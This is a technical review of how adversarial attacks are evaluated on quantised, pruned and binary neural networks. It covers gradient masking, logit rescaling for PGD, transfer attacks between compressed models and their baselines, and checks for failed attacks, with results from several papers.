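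A smaller $\beta$ is not always better. It shrinks the term $\beta J$ and can also worsen the gradient's direction, which affects PGD even though PGD uses only the gradient's sign. With nearly equal weights on the wrong labels, the attack pushes to raise every wrong label's score at once, when raising one would be enough. This may be why a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 made PGD weaker on an adversarially trained full-precision network, leaving 61.27 per cent accuracy instead of 48.73.

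Gupta and Ajanthan therefore propose two ways of choosing the constant. Network Jacobian scaling starts from the singular values of $J$, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a signal passing through it. It sets $\beta$ to 1 divided by their mean, estimated from 100 test images, so that on average the signal keeps its size. It then lowers $\beta$ if necessary, so that the correct label's probability stays at least $\tau$ below 1. With $d$ labels and a gap of $g$ between the highest and lowest logits, this is guaranteed if

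$$\beta < \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{(d-1)(1-\tau)}{\tau}.$$

With their value of $\tau=0.01$, and with $d=3$ and $g=160$ as in the example, $\beta$ must be below 0.033. The mean singular value of their ResNet-18 with binary weights was 35.3, which gives $\beta=0.028$, the value in the third row.

Hessian norm scaling needs no hand-picked $\tau$. It tries 100 values of $\beta$ for each image and picks the one that makes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, as large as possible. For a network built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the Hessian is almost everywhere

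$$\beta^2 J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big) J.$$

This is zero when $\beta$ is zero and when $\beta$ is so large that one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. Its maximum is in between, where both factors of the gradient are usable.

Both methods are fast. One FGSM step took about 0.015 seconds per image without rescaling, 0.016 with the Jacobian method and 0.093 with the Hessian method.

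### What the rescaled attack found

Gupta and Ajanthan attacked ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. These are their results for VGG-16, an older image network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet:

| VGG-16 version | Clean (%) | PGD, one start (%) | PGD, 20 starts (%) | Rescaled, Jacobian (%) | Rescaled, Hessian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
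| Full precision | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Under ordinary PGD, the fully binary network appears to have gained 78 points of robustness. The rescaled attack, also run from a single random start, shows that almost all of this gain was due to the weakness of ordinary PGD. Running ordinary PGD with twenty restarts only reduced the apparent gain to 59 points. Tuning the step size did not bring the accuracy of the binary ResNet-18s to zero either, because when the gradient is zero, a step of any size leaves the input unchanged.

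The pattern held on the four other binary-weight architectures they tested. PGD left them with between 9.11 and 43.14 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the rescaled attack left all of them with 0.00 per cent. These results do not show that binary networks are exactly as robust as full-precision ones. Showing that would require a robustness curve at smaller budgets.

Their measurements on ResNet-18 suggest why rescaling works. The average size of the error signal was about 0.009 for the full-precision network and 0.006 for the one with binary weights. PGD still fooled the full-precision network on every image, so small gradients alone are not enough to stop PGD. The binary-weight network differed in having many gradient entries that were exactly zero, between about 21 and 37 per cent judging by the average length of the gradient's sign vector. After rescaling, essentially none were zero.

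The gradient of the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations had essentially no zero entries even before rescaling, yet rescaling cut the network's accuracy under attack from 8.57 to 0.03 per cent. Since PGD does not use the gradient's size, the attack must have improved because the gradient's direction changed, as with the changing weights in the example. The attack on this network also depends on the straight-through estimator, because rounding sets the slope to zero and no value of $\beta$ can restore it.

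### Where rescaling is not enough, or not needed

An attack that uses no gradients avoids both problems, but it can still be weak. On the same fully binary ResNet-18, Square Attack left 21.45 per cent accuracy, while rescaled PGD left 0.03 per cent. A researcher who used Square Attack to check the ordinary PGD result of 8.57 per cent could have wrongly concluded that PGD was working well.

AutoAttack's DLR loss, which does not depend on the size of the logits, reduced the accuracy of the binary-weight ResNet-18 to zero, but Auto-PGD with this loss left the fully binary version at 6.32 per cent accuracy and the binary-weight VGG-16 at 8.23 per cent. It therefore makes sense to run attacks with both DLR and rescaled cross-entropy.

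When the perturbation's total (Euclidean) size was limited, a fully binary ResNet-50 kept 6.68 per cent accuracy under the stronger of the two rescaled attacks, against 0.07 per cent for the full-precision version. The difference may be a small real gain in robustness, or it may reflect a weakness in the attacks that rescaling did not remove.

Adversarially trained networks changed much less. Gupta and Ajanthan trained a full-precision ResNet-18 and three binary-weight versions with PGD, each version using a different binarisation method:

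| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | PGD (%) | Better rescaled attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 48.73 | 47.17 |
| Binary weights, BC | 41.29 | 39.34 |
| Binary weights, GD-tanh | 42.77 | 42.14 |
| Binary weights, MD-tanh-S | 41.34 | 40.67 |

Rescaling lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, so PGD without it had not greatly overestimated the robustness of any of these networks. Under the rescaled attack, the full-precision network is 5 to 8 points more accurate than the binary ones. Quantisation seems to have reduced robustness here, although a stronger attack would probably lower accuracy further on all four networks.

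Gupta and Ajanthan saw no masking on ImageNet, where ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely. Binarised networks for this larger dataset usually keep their first and last layers in full precision and multiply the output of each layer by a scaling factor, because full binarisation makes them too inaccurate. The scaling factors probably also prevent very large logits. Gupta and Ajanthan expected their method to expose masking in networks with several bits per value too, but tested only binary ones.

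### Searching the binary network directly

Khalil and colleagues avoided gradients by writing the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables are the change to each pixel and the state of each binary neuron, and the constraints reproduce the network's arithmetic. The solver looks for the allowed perturbation that maximises the score of a chosen wrong label relative to that of the predicted label.

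If the solver finishes, its answer is provably the best possible, so there is no attack slack for the target label. Khalil and colleagues always targeted the label with the second-highest score, so an attack aimed at a third label might still succeed where theirs could not.

The difficulty is the running time. With a budget of 0.01 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the solver took an average of 27 seconds per image on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and 777 seconds with 200 neurons per layer.

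Khalil and colleagues therefore designed a faster search, IProp, which works backwards through the network:

1. Find the activations in the last hidden layer that would most favour the wrong label.
2. Choose a few neurons that are not yet in the desired state and add them to the targets.
3. Find activations in the layer before that would produce as many of the targets as possible, and repeat this back to the first hidden layer.
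4. Find an allowed change to the pixels that produces as many of the first layer's targets as possible.
5. Run the altered image through the real network, keep the change if it helps, and start again from step 2.

In tests on 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, IProp fooled nearly all the networks more often than repeated FGSM with the straight-through estimator. The networks were fully connected, with two to five hidden layers. FGSM mostly stopped improving after about 30 seconds. Gradient attacks had therefore been missing adversarial examples on these networks.

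Gradients can still be useful for attacking binary networks. Gupta and Ajanthan later attacked an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, and rescaled PGD changed more predictions than IProp at the budgets they tried. Exact search is still useful on small networks because it can measure how much a faster attack misses.

### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Galloway and colleagues reported in 2017 that binary networks resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones, but their own experiments show that much of this advantage came from gradient masking. They attacked small convolutional networks on MNIST using FGSM with a budget of 0.3. With 256 filters in the first layer, the full-precision network kept 17 per cent accuracy and the binary one kept 78 per cent. A third network, also binary, multiplied its hidden activations by a small learned number, which kept the logits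 low, and its accuracy under the same attack was 16 per cent.

All three networks classified about 98 to 99 per cent of clean digits correctly, so clean accuracy does not explain the 62-point difference between the two binary networks. Adversarial examples computed on a substitute network reversed the original ranking. The full-precision network classified 73 per cent of them correctly and the plain binary network 39 per cent. Galloway and colleagues compared the effect to defensive distillation.

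They had more confidence in binary networks under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which left a plain binary network with 19 per cent accuracy after 1,000 iterations. Full-precision networks had fallen to zero long before that. A binary network that drew some of its weights at random on every run fell from 71 per cent after 100 iterations to 38 per cent after 1,000. Accuracy was still falling so fast that the attack had not converged. A better test would be to average the gradient over several draws of the weights, as Athalye and colleagues did against other randomised defences.

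Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2019. They rounded only the activations of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255:

| Activations | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8 | 39.3 |
| 5 bits | 94.7 | 30.2 |
| 4 bits | 93.9 | 19.0 |
| 3 bits | 92.8 | 14.1 |
| 2 bits | 84.9 | 8.5 |

They explain the losses by error amplification. Rounding to whole numbers removes a small perturbation, since 0.3 and 0.4 both become 0. But it enlarges a bigger one, since 0.3 and 0.6 become 0 and 1, and a difference of 0.3 grows to 1. In the first layer of their network, 3-bit rounding reduced the relative effect of perturbations up to about 3/255 and increased it above that. Later layers amplify the perturbation further, so even one that starts small can eventually push a value across a rounding threshold.

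The mechanism is plausible, but the FGSM figures do not prove that quantisation makes the network less robust. In the same paper, a ten-step PGD attack with the same budget reduced the full-precision baseline to 1 per cent accuracy. FGSM therefore overstated the baseline's robust accuracy by at least 38 points, which is more than the baseline's lead over any of the quantised networks. That lead may exist only because FGSM worked better on the quantised networks.

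Their remedy, defensive quantisation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l \|W_l^\top W_l-I\|^2.$$

The penalty pushes each layer's weight matrix $W_l$ towards one that does not stretch its input, so that disturbances stay small enough for rounding to remove. At the largest penalty weight in the main comparison, FGSM accuracy was 49.1 per cent at full precision and 51.8 per cent with 5-bit activations. The penalty alone gained almost 10 points, and quantisation added another 2.7.

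Even this combined gain largely disappears under stronger attacks. With ordinary training and 1-bit activations, the network with defensive quantisation had 4 per cent accuracy under white-box PGD. Under PGD examples transferred from another network, it had 50 per cent, against 64 for the undefended baseline. Lin and colleagues say that their method consistently improves black-box robustness, but here it reduced it. When added to PGD adversarial training, the method raised white-box PGD accuracy from 44 to 50 per cent. Without a full-precision network trained with the same penalty, we can't tell how much of that gain came from quantisation.

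They also found that the activation function can create masking. They adversarially trained two ResNet-18s with 2-bit activations, one with tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, and one with ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6. Under white-box PGD, accuracy was 71.03 per cent for the tanh network, 48.90 for the ReLU6 network and 50.51 at full precision. A transfer attack should be weaker, but it reduced the tanh network's accuracy to 61.57 per cent, so at least part of that network's 20-point lead over full precision was false.

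### ARBiBench and equal numbers of queries

*ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a broader comparison, with seven binarisation methods and ten attacks on ResNet-18. It scores each network by the ratio of robust to clean accuracy. Under white-box attacks, the binary networks were generally less robust than full-precision ones on CIFAR-10 and more robust on ImageNet.

The reversal remains when the ratios are converted back to robust accuracy. Under PGD on ImageNet, robust accuracy was about 1.7 per cent for the full-precision network and 14.3 per cent for BNN, the original binarisation method. The text gives the attack budget as 0.003, but the caption to the results says 0.03.

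To look for a cause, Zhao and colleagues built a ten-class subset of ImageNet and used PGD to attack a full-precision network and a BNN. The full-precision network was more robust with 6,000 training images per class, but the BNN was more robust with 1,200. The BNN was also more robust when both networks were made eight times narrower, while changing the image resolution did not affect which network was more robust. Binary networks may therefore have a real advantage when data or capacity is limited.

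Masking is another possibility, because Zhao and colleagues did not rescale the logits. BNN's ratio under PGD on ImageNet was 26 per cent, while three methods that use scaling factors, XNOR-Net, DoReFa and XNOR-Net++, scored between 6 and 13 per cent. Galloway and colleagues' learned scaling had similarly removed an apparent gain. A rescaled attack on these networks would help decide between the two explanations.

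Zhao and colleagues also conclude that binary networks are consistently more robust to black-box attacks. Their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.03, about 8/255, show why this needs care. The figures are again ratios to clean accuracy:

| Attack | Full precision (%) | Seven binary networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, white-box | 7.87 | 0.00 to 4.64 |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 18.20 | 17.48 to 28.44 |
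| Evolutionary attack, 10,000 queries | 37.79 | 78.51 to 81.66 |

The evolutionary attack uses only the predicted label and searches by trial and error. It makes the binary networks look about twice as robust as the full-precision one, but PGD found adversarial examples within the same budget for nearly all the images that these networks classify correctly. The evolutionary attack therefore overestimated accuracy under attack by at least 74 percentage points for every binary network and about 30 for the full-precision one. These figures could be off by a few points because the evolutionary attack used only 500 images.

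Zhao and colleagues explain the black-box results with heat maps of the pixels that matter most to each prediction. In binary networks these pixels form smaller, more concentrated regions. An attacker who has to guess is therefore less likely to hit them in a given number of queries, while one with the gradient can find them immediately. Piecewise constant outputs may also contribute to these results, because many small trial changes to the input would leave the output unchanged.

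Both explanations concern how long the search takes, and neither implies that fewer adversarial examples exist. If the protected service limits attackers to 10,000 queries, slowing them down helps, at least against this attack. A claim about robustness without such a limit would need attacks that had converged on both networks. Even at equal query counts, the advantage is inconsistent. Averaged over the three attacks that use the network's scores, five of the seven binary networks did worse than full precision on CIFAR-10.

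### EMPIR, an ensemble with mixed precision

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) tried to use the apparent robustness of quantised networks as a defence. It combined one full-precision network, meant to keep clean accuracy high, with two networks of 2 to 4 bits, meant to resist attacks, and the three voted on the label. Averaged over four white-box attacks, accuracy rose from 4.92 to 47.48 per cent on MNIST, from 11.58 to 26.78 on CIFAR-10 and from 10.34 to 20.86 on ImageNet.

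EMPIR's gains varied greatly between attacks. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by 35 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack but by only 3 under PGD, from 10.69 to 13.55 per cent. Sen and colleagues also report that EMPIR outperformed PGD adversarial training on this dataset. But their adversarially trained network scored 8.52 per cent under PGD, below the undefended baseline, so the training had evidently failed. They had used a perturbation budget of 0.3, which lets every pixel change by almost a third of its range.

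Sen and colleagues' attack had a weakness. A vote has no gradient, so the attack averaged the gradients of the members that had voted for the winning label. If a quantised member has very large logits, it contributes almost nothing to this average, and the attack mostly follows the full-precision member. If the attack fools only that member, the other two still outvote it. Once its prediction changes, its gradient also drops out of the average, so later steps can reverse the change.

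Tramer and colleagues (2020) broke the defence. According to Gupta and Ajanthan, a minor change to the loss function was enough. An attacker could, for example, rescale the logits of each of the three members separately and add up their losses, so that every step attacks the whole ensemble.

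## What transferred attacks show

An attacker may not have access to the model on a phone. If a company made that model by compressing a public network, the attacker can compute adversarial examples on the public network and try them on the phone. Researchers often test compressed models the same way, which is convenient for quantised networks because their own gradients can vanish. But a model that resists its baseline's adversarial examples can still be easy to fool.

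### The two-by-two design

A complete test computes adversarial examples on each network and tries both sets on both networks. In this invented example, both networks have 90 per cent clean accuracy, and the table gives their accuracy under attack:

| Examples made on | Tested on the baseline (%) | Tested on the compressed model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 60 |
| Compressed model | 65 | 20 |

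The two 20 per cent figures come from direct attacks, in which the attacker has the model being attacked, and they show no difference in robustness. The 60 per cent figure applies to an attacker who has only the baseline, such as a public network. The 65 per cent figure applies to someone who extracts the compressed model from a device and uses it to attack the larger network on the company's servers.

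The top row compares a white-box attack on the baseline with a transfer attack on the compressed model. A researcher who tests only the baseline's examples sees only this row, and might wrongly conclude that compression added 40 points of robustness. The direct attack shows that the compressed model's true robust accuracy is at least 40 points below the 60 in that row.

A compressed model can resist attacks transferred from its baseline without being more robust. Suppose the baseline classifies an image by the brightness of its left half and the compressed model by the brightness of its right half. An attacker who has only the baseline darkens the left half, which has no effect on the compressed model. But with access to the compressed model, the attacker could fool it just as easily by darkening the right half.

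Successful transfers are more informative than failed ones because they can show that a direct attack was too weak. If transferred attacks succeed on more inputs than a direct attack does, the direct attack must have missed some of the model's failures.

### The Cambridge study

In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues at Cambridge (2019) studied direct attacks on compressed models and attacks transferred in both directions between compressed models and their baselines. They tested two small networks: LeNet5, with 99.36 per cent clean accuracy on MNIST digits, and CifarNet, with 85.93 per cent on CIFAR-10. They either pruned individual weights or rounded both weights and activations, then retrained each compressed network for at least 300 epochs. They used three attacks: repeated FGSM, a variant that also uses the gradient's size, and DeepFool, which moves an image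 towards the nearest decision boundary.

When pruning was light, adversarial examples made on either the baseline or the pruned network also worked on the other. The baseline's examples were slightly less effective against the pruned network at the sparsity where it had just stopped overfitting. At extreme sparsity, examples made on the pruned network no longer worked on the baseline, but by then the pruned network had often lost much of its accuracy on clean inputs. The paper's results section and list of contributions both report that these attacks fail, but its conclusion describes attacks from heavily pruned models as effective against the baseline.

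Quantising to more than 8 bits made little difference to transfer. At 4 bits, attacks transferred slightly less well in most of the tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to clipping, because a number with fewer bits before the binary point has a lower maximum. But their 4-bit format has one bit before the point and three after it, while their 8-bit format has two and six. Since the 4-bit format has fewer bits on both sides of the point, the comparison can't separate the effect of clipping from that of coarser rounding.

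They also ran a control without compression, training two copies of each network from different random starting weights and testing one copy's DeepFool examples on the other. Only 7 per cent transferred between the LeNet5 copies, and 60 per cent between the CifarNet copies. DeepFool's examples transfer unusually badly because it makes very small changes, but the result shows that transfer can be poor even without compression. Isolating the effect of pruning would require retraining the parent for the same 300 epochs as the pruned network.

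### Does "comparable robustness" follow?

Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, concluded that pruning leaves robustness about the same. They trained four ordinary image networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and MobileNet) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and removed 10 to 50 per cent of the filters. They computed adversarial examples on the unpruned base models, using seven attacks, and tried them on the base and pruned models. These are some of their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with filters ranked by the size of their weights:

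| Attack | Base (%) | 10% pruned (%) | 30% pruned (%) | 50% pruned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 70.4 |
| PGD | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Auto-PGD | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 68.3 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 60.4 |

The PGD figures are nearly equal, but the attack budget was 0.3, almost ten times 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even 8/255 is often too large to reveal differences in robustness between ordinarily trained networks, and 0.3 is far too large.

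The Carlini–Wagner attack ran for only ten iterations and left most answers correct. Accuracy under this attack is 9 to 10 points below clean accuracy in every column, so the differences between columns mostly reflect differences in clean accuracy. Clean accuracy depends partly on training, and the base models had only ten epochs while the pruned ones had extra fine-tuning.

Some of the results also vary too much to support a general conclusion. When Vora and colleagues used a different rule for choosing filters, removing 10 per cent of them raised DenseNet-121's accuracy under PGD from 7.1 to 18.4 per cent, but removing 20 per cent left it at 6.8 per cent. Repeated training runs would show whether the 11-point gain was due to chance.

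Even the base column may not come from a direct attack. Vora and colleagues describe an attacker who does not know the victim's weights and trains a substitute model, called a surrogate. They also attribute the high Carlini–Wagner accuracies to the surrogate. If they used a separate surrogate, their experiment includes neither of the two direct attacks.

These results support the narrower claim that pruning gives little protection against an attacker who has the base model, at least at these large budgets. This matters in practice because companies often start from public networks. The results do not establish "comparable robustness" in general, because an attacker who has the pruned model could search for perturbations that fool it specifically.

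### Universal perturbations and quantised networks

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that fools a network when added to many different images, so an attacker can prepare it in advance. In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) computed universal perturbations with a budget of 10/255 on a ResNet-18 and nine compressed versions of it, then tested every perturbation on all ten networks.

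On CIFAR-10, direct attacks missed some failures of the networks with 2 to 4 bits, which made quantisation seem to improve robustness. Patterns computed on these networks caused errors on about 54 to 63 per cent of images, while patterns transferred from the full-precision or conventionally pruned networks caused errors on 67 per cent or more. Matachana and colleagues attribute the missed failures to gradient masking. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, quantisation did not raise robustness under direct attack or change transfer much.

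Pruning after training hardly affected transfer on either dataset. Soft filter pruning, which sets filters to zero during training but lets them recover, had a larger effect. Patterns made on the soft-pruned network were only about half as harmful to the full network as patterns made on the full network. The soft-pruned network also resisted other networks' patterns better, although its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.51 per cent, compared with 94.02 per cent for the full network.

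Matachana and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the different features a network learns when it is pruned during training. That is plausible, but the Cambridge control suggests that separate training runs could also be the cause, since they can give two networks different weaknesses even without pruning. A second full ResNet-18 trained from a new random seed would help distinguish the two explanations.

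One suggested defense is for a company to put differently compressed versions of a model on its devices, so that one adversarial pattern would not fool them all. This would make a mass attack harder, but each version would still be open to a direct attack.

Other studies disagree about whether attacks transfer to quantised networks. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found very poor transfer between full-precision and quantised networks, and between networks with different numbers of bits. They attribute this to changes in value caused by rounding and to gradients that point in different directions. They still concluded that quantisation offers no robust protection.

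*Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports the opposite for 8-bit hardware. Examples computed on surrogate models worked about equally well on the hardware and on full-precision models, although the paper also describes the attack as less effective on full-precision models. The number of bits may explain part of the conflict, because Bernhard and colleagues included networks with one bit per weight. It can't explain all of it, because Matachana and colleagues' patterns transferred well to networks with 2 to 4 bits.

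### Pruning designed to resist transfer

Greedy adversarial pruning, which O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, introduced, removes the weights that seem to contribute most to errors on adversarial examples, instead of the least important ones. For each weight $\theta_n$ it computes

$$g_n = \sum_{(x,y)} \nabla_{\theta_n}\ell(x_{\mathrm{adv}}, y; \theta),$$

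where $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is an adversarial version of the training image $x$. It then deletes the weights with the highest $g_n$ and fine-tunes the network for 40 epochs.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues tested four image networks on CIFAR-10 at compression ratios from 2 to 32, using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. When they ranked weights across the whole network, the pruned networks' accuracy on adversarial examples made for the unpruned originals was never far below their clean accuracy. Under direct attack, no pruning method kept enough accuracy to count as a defence. They conclude that their method moves the adversarial examples without eliminating them.

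The reason for the resistance is less clear, because the pruning rule ignores the sign of the weight. Setting a weight $\theta_n$ with gradient $g_n$ to zero changes the loss on the adversarial examples by roughly $-\theta_n g_n$. If the gradient is 2, deleting a weight of 0.5 lowers the loss by about 1, but deleting a weight of −0.5 raises it by about 1.

Random pruning also gave high accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from the parent at low compression ratios. This suggests that any large disruption followed by fine-tuning may be enough to make a network's weaknesses differ from its parent's. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues made the transferred examples from training images, the same data that guided the pruning, so the resistance might be weaker on new images.

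They could not differentiate the 8-bit quantised networks, so they attacked them using gradients from the full-precision versions. The adversarial accuracy they report for these networks is therefore accuracy under a transfer attack, and the small gain they usually saw after quantisation may only reflect attacks that transferred imperfectly.

### Disagreement is not lower robustness

An attacker can also look for inputs that fool the compressed model but not the original. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack called DIVA that finds such inputs by raising the compressed model's loss while keeping the original's low. Companies often use the original model to investigate suspicious inputs, so an input that fools only the compressed model is hard to detect.

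The compressed model and its original disagree even without an attack. A quantised ResNet-50 had 70.1 per cent clean accuracy, 2 points below the original. The original alone was right on 1,510 images and the quantised model alone on 925, together 8.1 per cent of the test set. The DIVA attack makes such disagreements much more common. With full access to both models, it fooled the compressed model but not the original in 92.3 to 97 per cent of cases for quantisation, and in 98 to 100 per cent for pruning.

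These rates are alarming for a company that relies on the original model for checking, but they do not show that compression reduced robustness. Let $D_c$ be the share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation fools the compressed model $c$ while the baseline $b$ stays correct, and let $D_b$ be the share with the roles reversed. Then

$$D_c \le 1-R(c), \qquad D_b \le 1-R(b).$$

$D_c$ and $D_b$ could both be 95 per cent even if neither network has any true robust accuracy. When an input fools only the compressed model, a different perturbation of the same image may still fool the baseline. Hao and colleagues found that ordinary PGD examples made on the quantised ResNet-50 also fooled the original.

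Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Spear*, make a similar attack the basis of a robustness test. They object to testing a compressed model only on adversarial examples made on the dense one, because this misses inputs that affect only the compressed model. Spear trains one network to create perturbations and another, the detector, to tell altered images from unaltered ones. The combined loss is

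$$\alpha_1 L_p(I_b)+\frac{\alpha_2}{L_p(I_a)}+\beta_1 L_d(I_b)+\frac{\beta_2}{L_d(I_a)}+\gamma L_a.$$

Here $I_b$ is an unaltered image and $I_a$ is an attacked one. $L_p$ measures how much the dense and compressed models differ in their predicted labels, and $L_d$ measures how much they differ in their output probabilities. Minimising the two fractions makes the models disagree on attacked images. $L_a$ comes from the detector and keeps the perturbation hard to see.

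As written, this loss rewards disagreement in either direction, including cases where the dense model is wrong and the compressed model is right. The test therefore needs the dense model's accuracy on the same inputs. For image classification, Yu and colleagues report that Spear reduced the compressed models' accuracy at least about as much as other attacks did, with a trivial effect on the dense model. For object detection, they give no score for the dense model under Spear. These are average-precision scores, on which higher is better, for the detector Mask R-CNN at the larger of two budgets:

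| Version | PGD | Spear |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 35.1 | – |
| 90% pruned | 34.7 | 32.3 |
| 50% pruned, 16-bit | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| 8-bit | 35.6 | 33.1 |

Spear lowered the compressed models' scores by 2.4 to 3.2 points more than PGD did, so PGD had missed some failures. But comparing the 8-bit model's 33.1 with the dense model's 35.1 would be unfair, because only the compressed model was tested with an attack designed for it. Under PGD, the 8-bit model scored slightly higher than the dense one. A version of Spear that searches for inputs that fool only the dense model would make the comparison fairer.

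Yu and colleagues also removed one part of the loss at a time. Removing either of the terms for unaltered images, $L_p(I_b)$ and $L_d(I_b)$, should make no difference, because both models' weights are fixed and so these terms don't depend on the perturbation. Yet removing either one raised a compressed ResNet-50's accuracy under attack by 0.3 to 3.2 points. Either the software does something that the formula leaves out, or results vary by a few points from one training run to the next. If results vary that much, Spear's lead over PGD is less certain.

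### AERIAL

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, ran all four parts of the two-by-two design on networks that use EEG recordings from 22 electrodes to predict which of four movements a person is imagining. The recordings come from nine people, each with separate sessions for training and testing. Rehman and Shafique trained two small networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, from three random seeds.

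They pruned 30, 50 or 70 per cent of EEGNet's weights and fine-tuned the network afterwards. They also simulated 8-bit quantisation in two ways, by rounding a finished network and by fine-tuning it with the rounding in place. The simulation uses ordinary arithmetic to imitate the rounding, so they could compute gradients for an attack. PGD ran for 20 steps from five starting points. These are EEGNet's results at a budget of 0.005, measured on standardised signals:

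| EEGNet version | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under direct PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.39 | 22.83 |
| 30% pruned | 57.47 | 23.06 |
| 50% pruned | 58.38 | 23.60 |
| 70% pruned | 25.96 | 24.01 |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.42 | 22.57 |
| 8-bit, fine-tuned with rounding | 57.45 | 22.52 |

The 70 per cent pruned network has the highest accuracy under attack, only 2 points below its clean accuracy, but both accuracies are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four equally common classes. The other compressed versions are within 1 point of full precision on both measures. ShallowConvNet's accuracy under attack is similarly stable, at about 42 per cent at full precision, after 50 per cent pruning and after 8-bit rounding.

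To compare transfer, Rehman and Shafique divide the accuracy that a transferred attack removes by the accuracy that a direct attack removes from the same network:

$$\mathrm{TE}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{direct}}}.$$

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the transferred attack is as effective as the direct one. The paper also compares input gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

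| Compressed version | TE, full precision to compressed | TE, compressed to full precision | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, 50% pruned | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| EEGNet, 8-bit, rounded after training | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EEGNet, 8-bit, fine-tuned with rounding | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| ShallowConvNet, 50% pruned | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit, rounded after training | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

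Pruning half the weights weakened transfer slightly in both directions, for both networks and all nine people. On average, a direct attack reduces the full-precision EEGNet's accuracy to 22.8 per cent, and an attack made on the pruned version reduces it to about 25.3 per cent. Someone who extracted the pruned model from a device could still use it to do nearly as much damage to the original as a direct attack would.

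Changes in the gradients could plausibly explain the differences in transfer. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. After 50 per cent pruning, these signs matched those of the full-precision EEGNet on 86 per cent of input values, compared with 99 per cent after 8-bit rounding. But differences between people in gradient similarity did not consistently predict differences in transfer, and Rehman and Shafique do not claim to have shown a cause. Fine-tuning could also have changed the gradients, although their fine-tuned 8-bit network stayed very close to the full-precision one.

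In a pilot test of the direct attack's strength, 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD all gave 37.36 per cent accuracy. The 8-bit networks showed no sign of severe gradient masking, since adversarial examples made on the full-precision network were slightly less effective against them than those made directly on the 8-bit networks. However, all the attacks used gradients, so similar results from an attack without gradients would strengthen the evidence for equal robustness.

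A simulation may round differently from a real device, so Rehman and Shafique also ran the networks they had rounded after training on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running AI models. The device used 8-bit arithmetic where it could and 32-bit arithmetic elsewhere. The simulated and real versions of EEGNet gave the same answer on 97.4 per cent of clean inputs and 97.8 per cent of attacked ones. For ShallowConvNet, the figures were 94.9 and 95.0 per cent. Accuracy differed by less than 1 point in every case, so the simulation was a good guide to how the device responds to these attacks. The check used one random seed and no pruned networks.

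The 8-bit version of ShallowConvNet ran with 26 per cent less delay on the device and used 21 per cent less power. The 8-bit version of EEGNet took about twice as long as the full-precision version, probably because the device had to convert numbers between 8 and 32 bits. It was also no more robust.

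## Checking whether a gain comes from a failed attack

A transferred attack that beats a direct one is one of several signs that the direct attack failed. Most are quick to check, and they matter most when a compressed model seems more robust than its baseline.

### Five warning signs

An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run any black-box attack, so full access can't make the attacker weaker. If a black-box or transfer attack succeeds more often than the white-box one, the white-box attack has missed some of the model's failures, often because of masked gradients. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, because averages can hide the problem. Suppose a white-box gradient attack fools a model on 600 of 1,000 images and a black-box attack fools it on 500. The averages look normal, but if 80 of those 500 images are not among the 600, the white-box attack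 missed at least 80 failures.

An iterative attack should succeed at least as often as a one-step attack such as FGSM, because it can take the same first step, keep the result and search further. If it succeeds on fewer images, its steps may be too small, or the gradients may point away from adversarial examples that one large step would reach.

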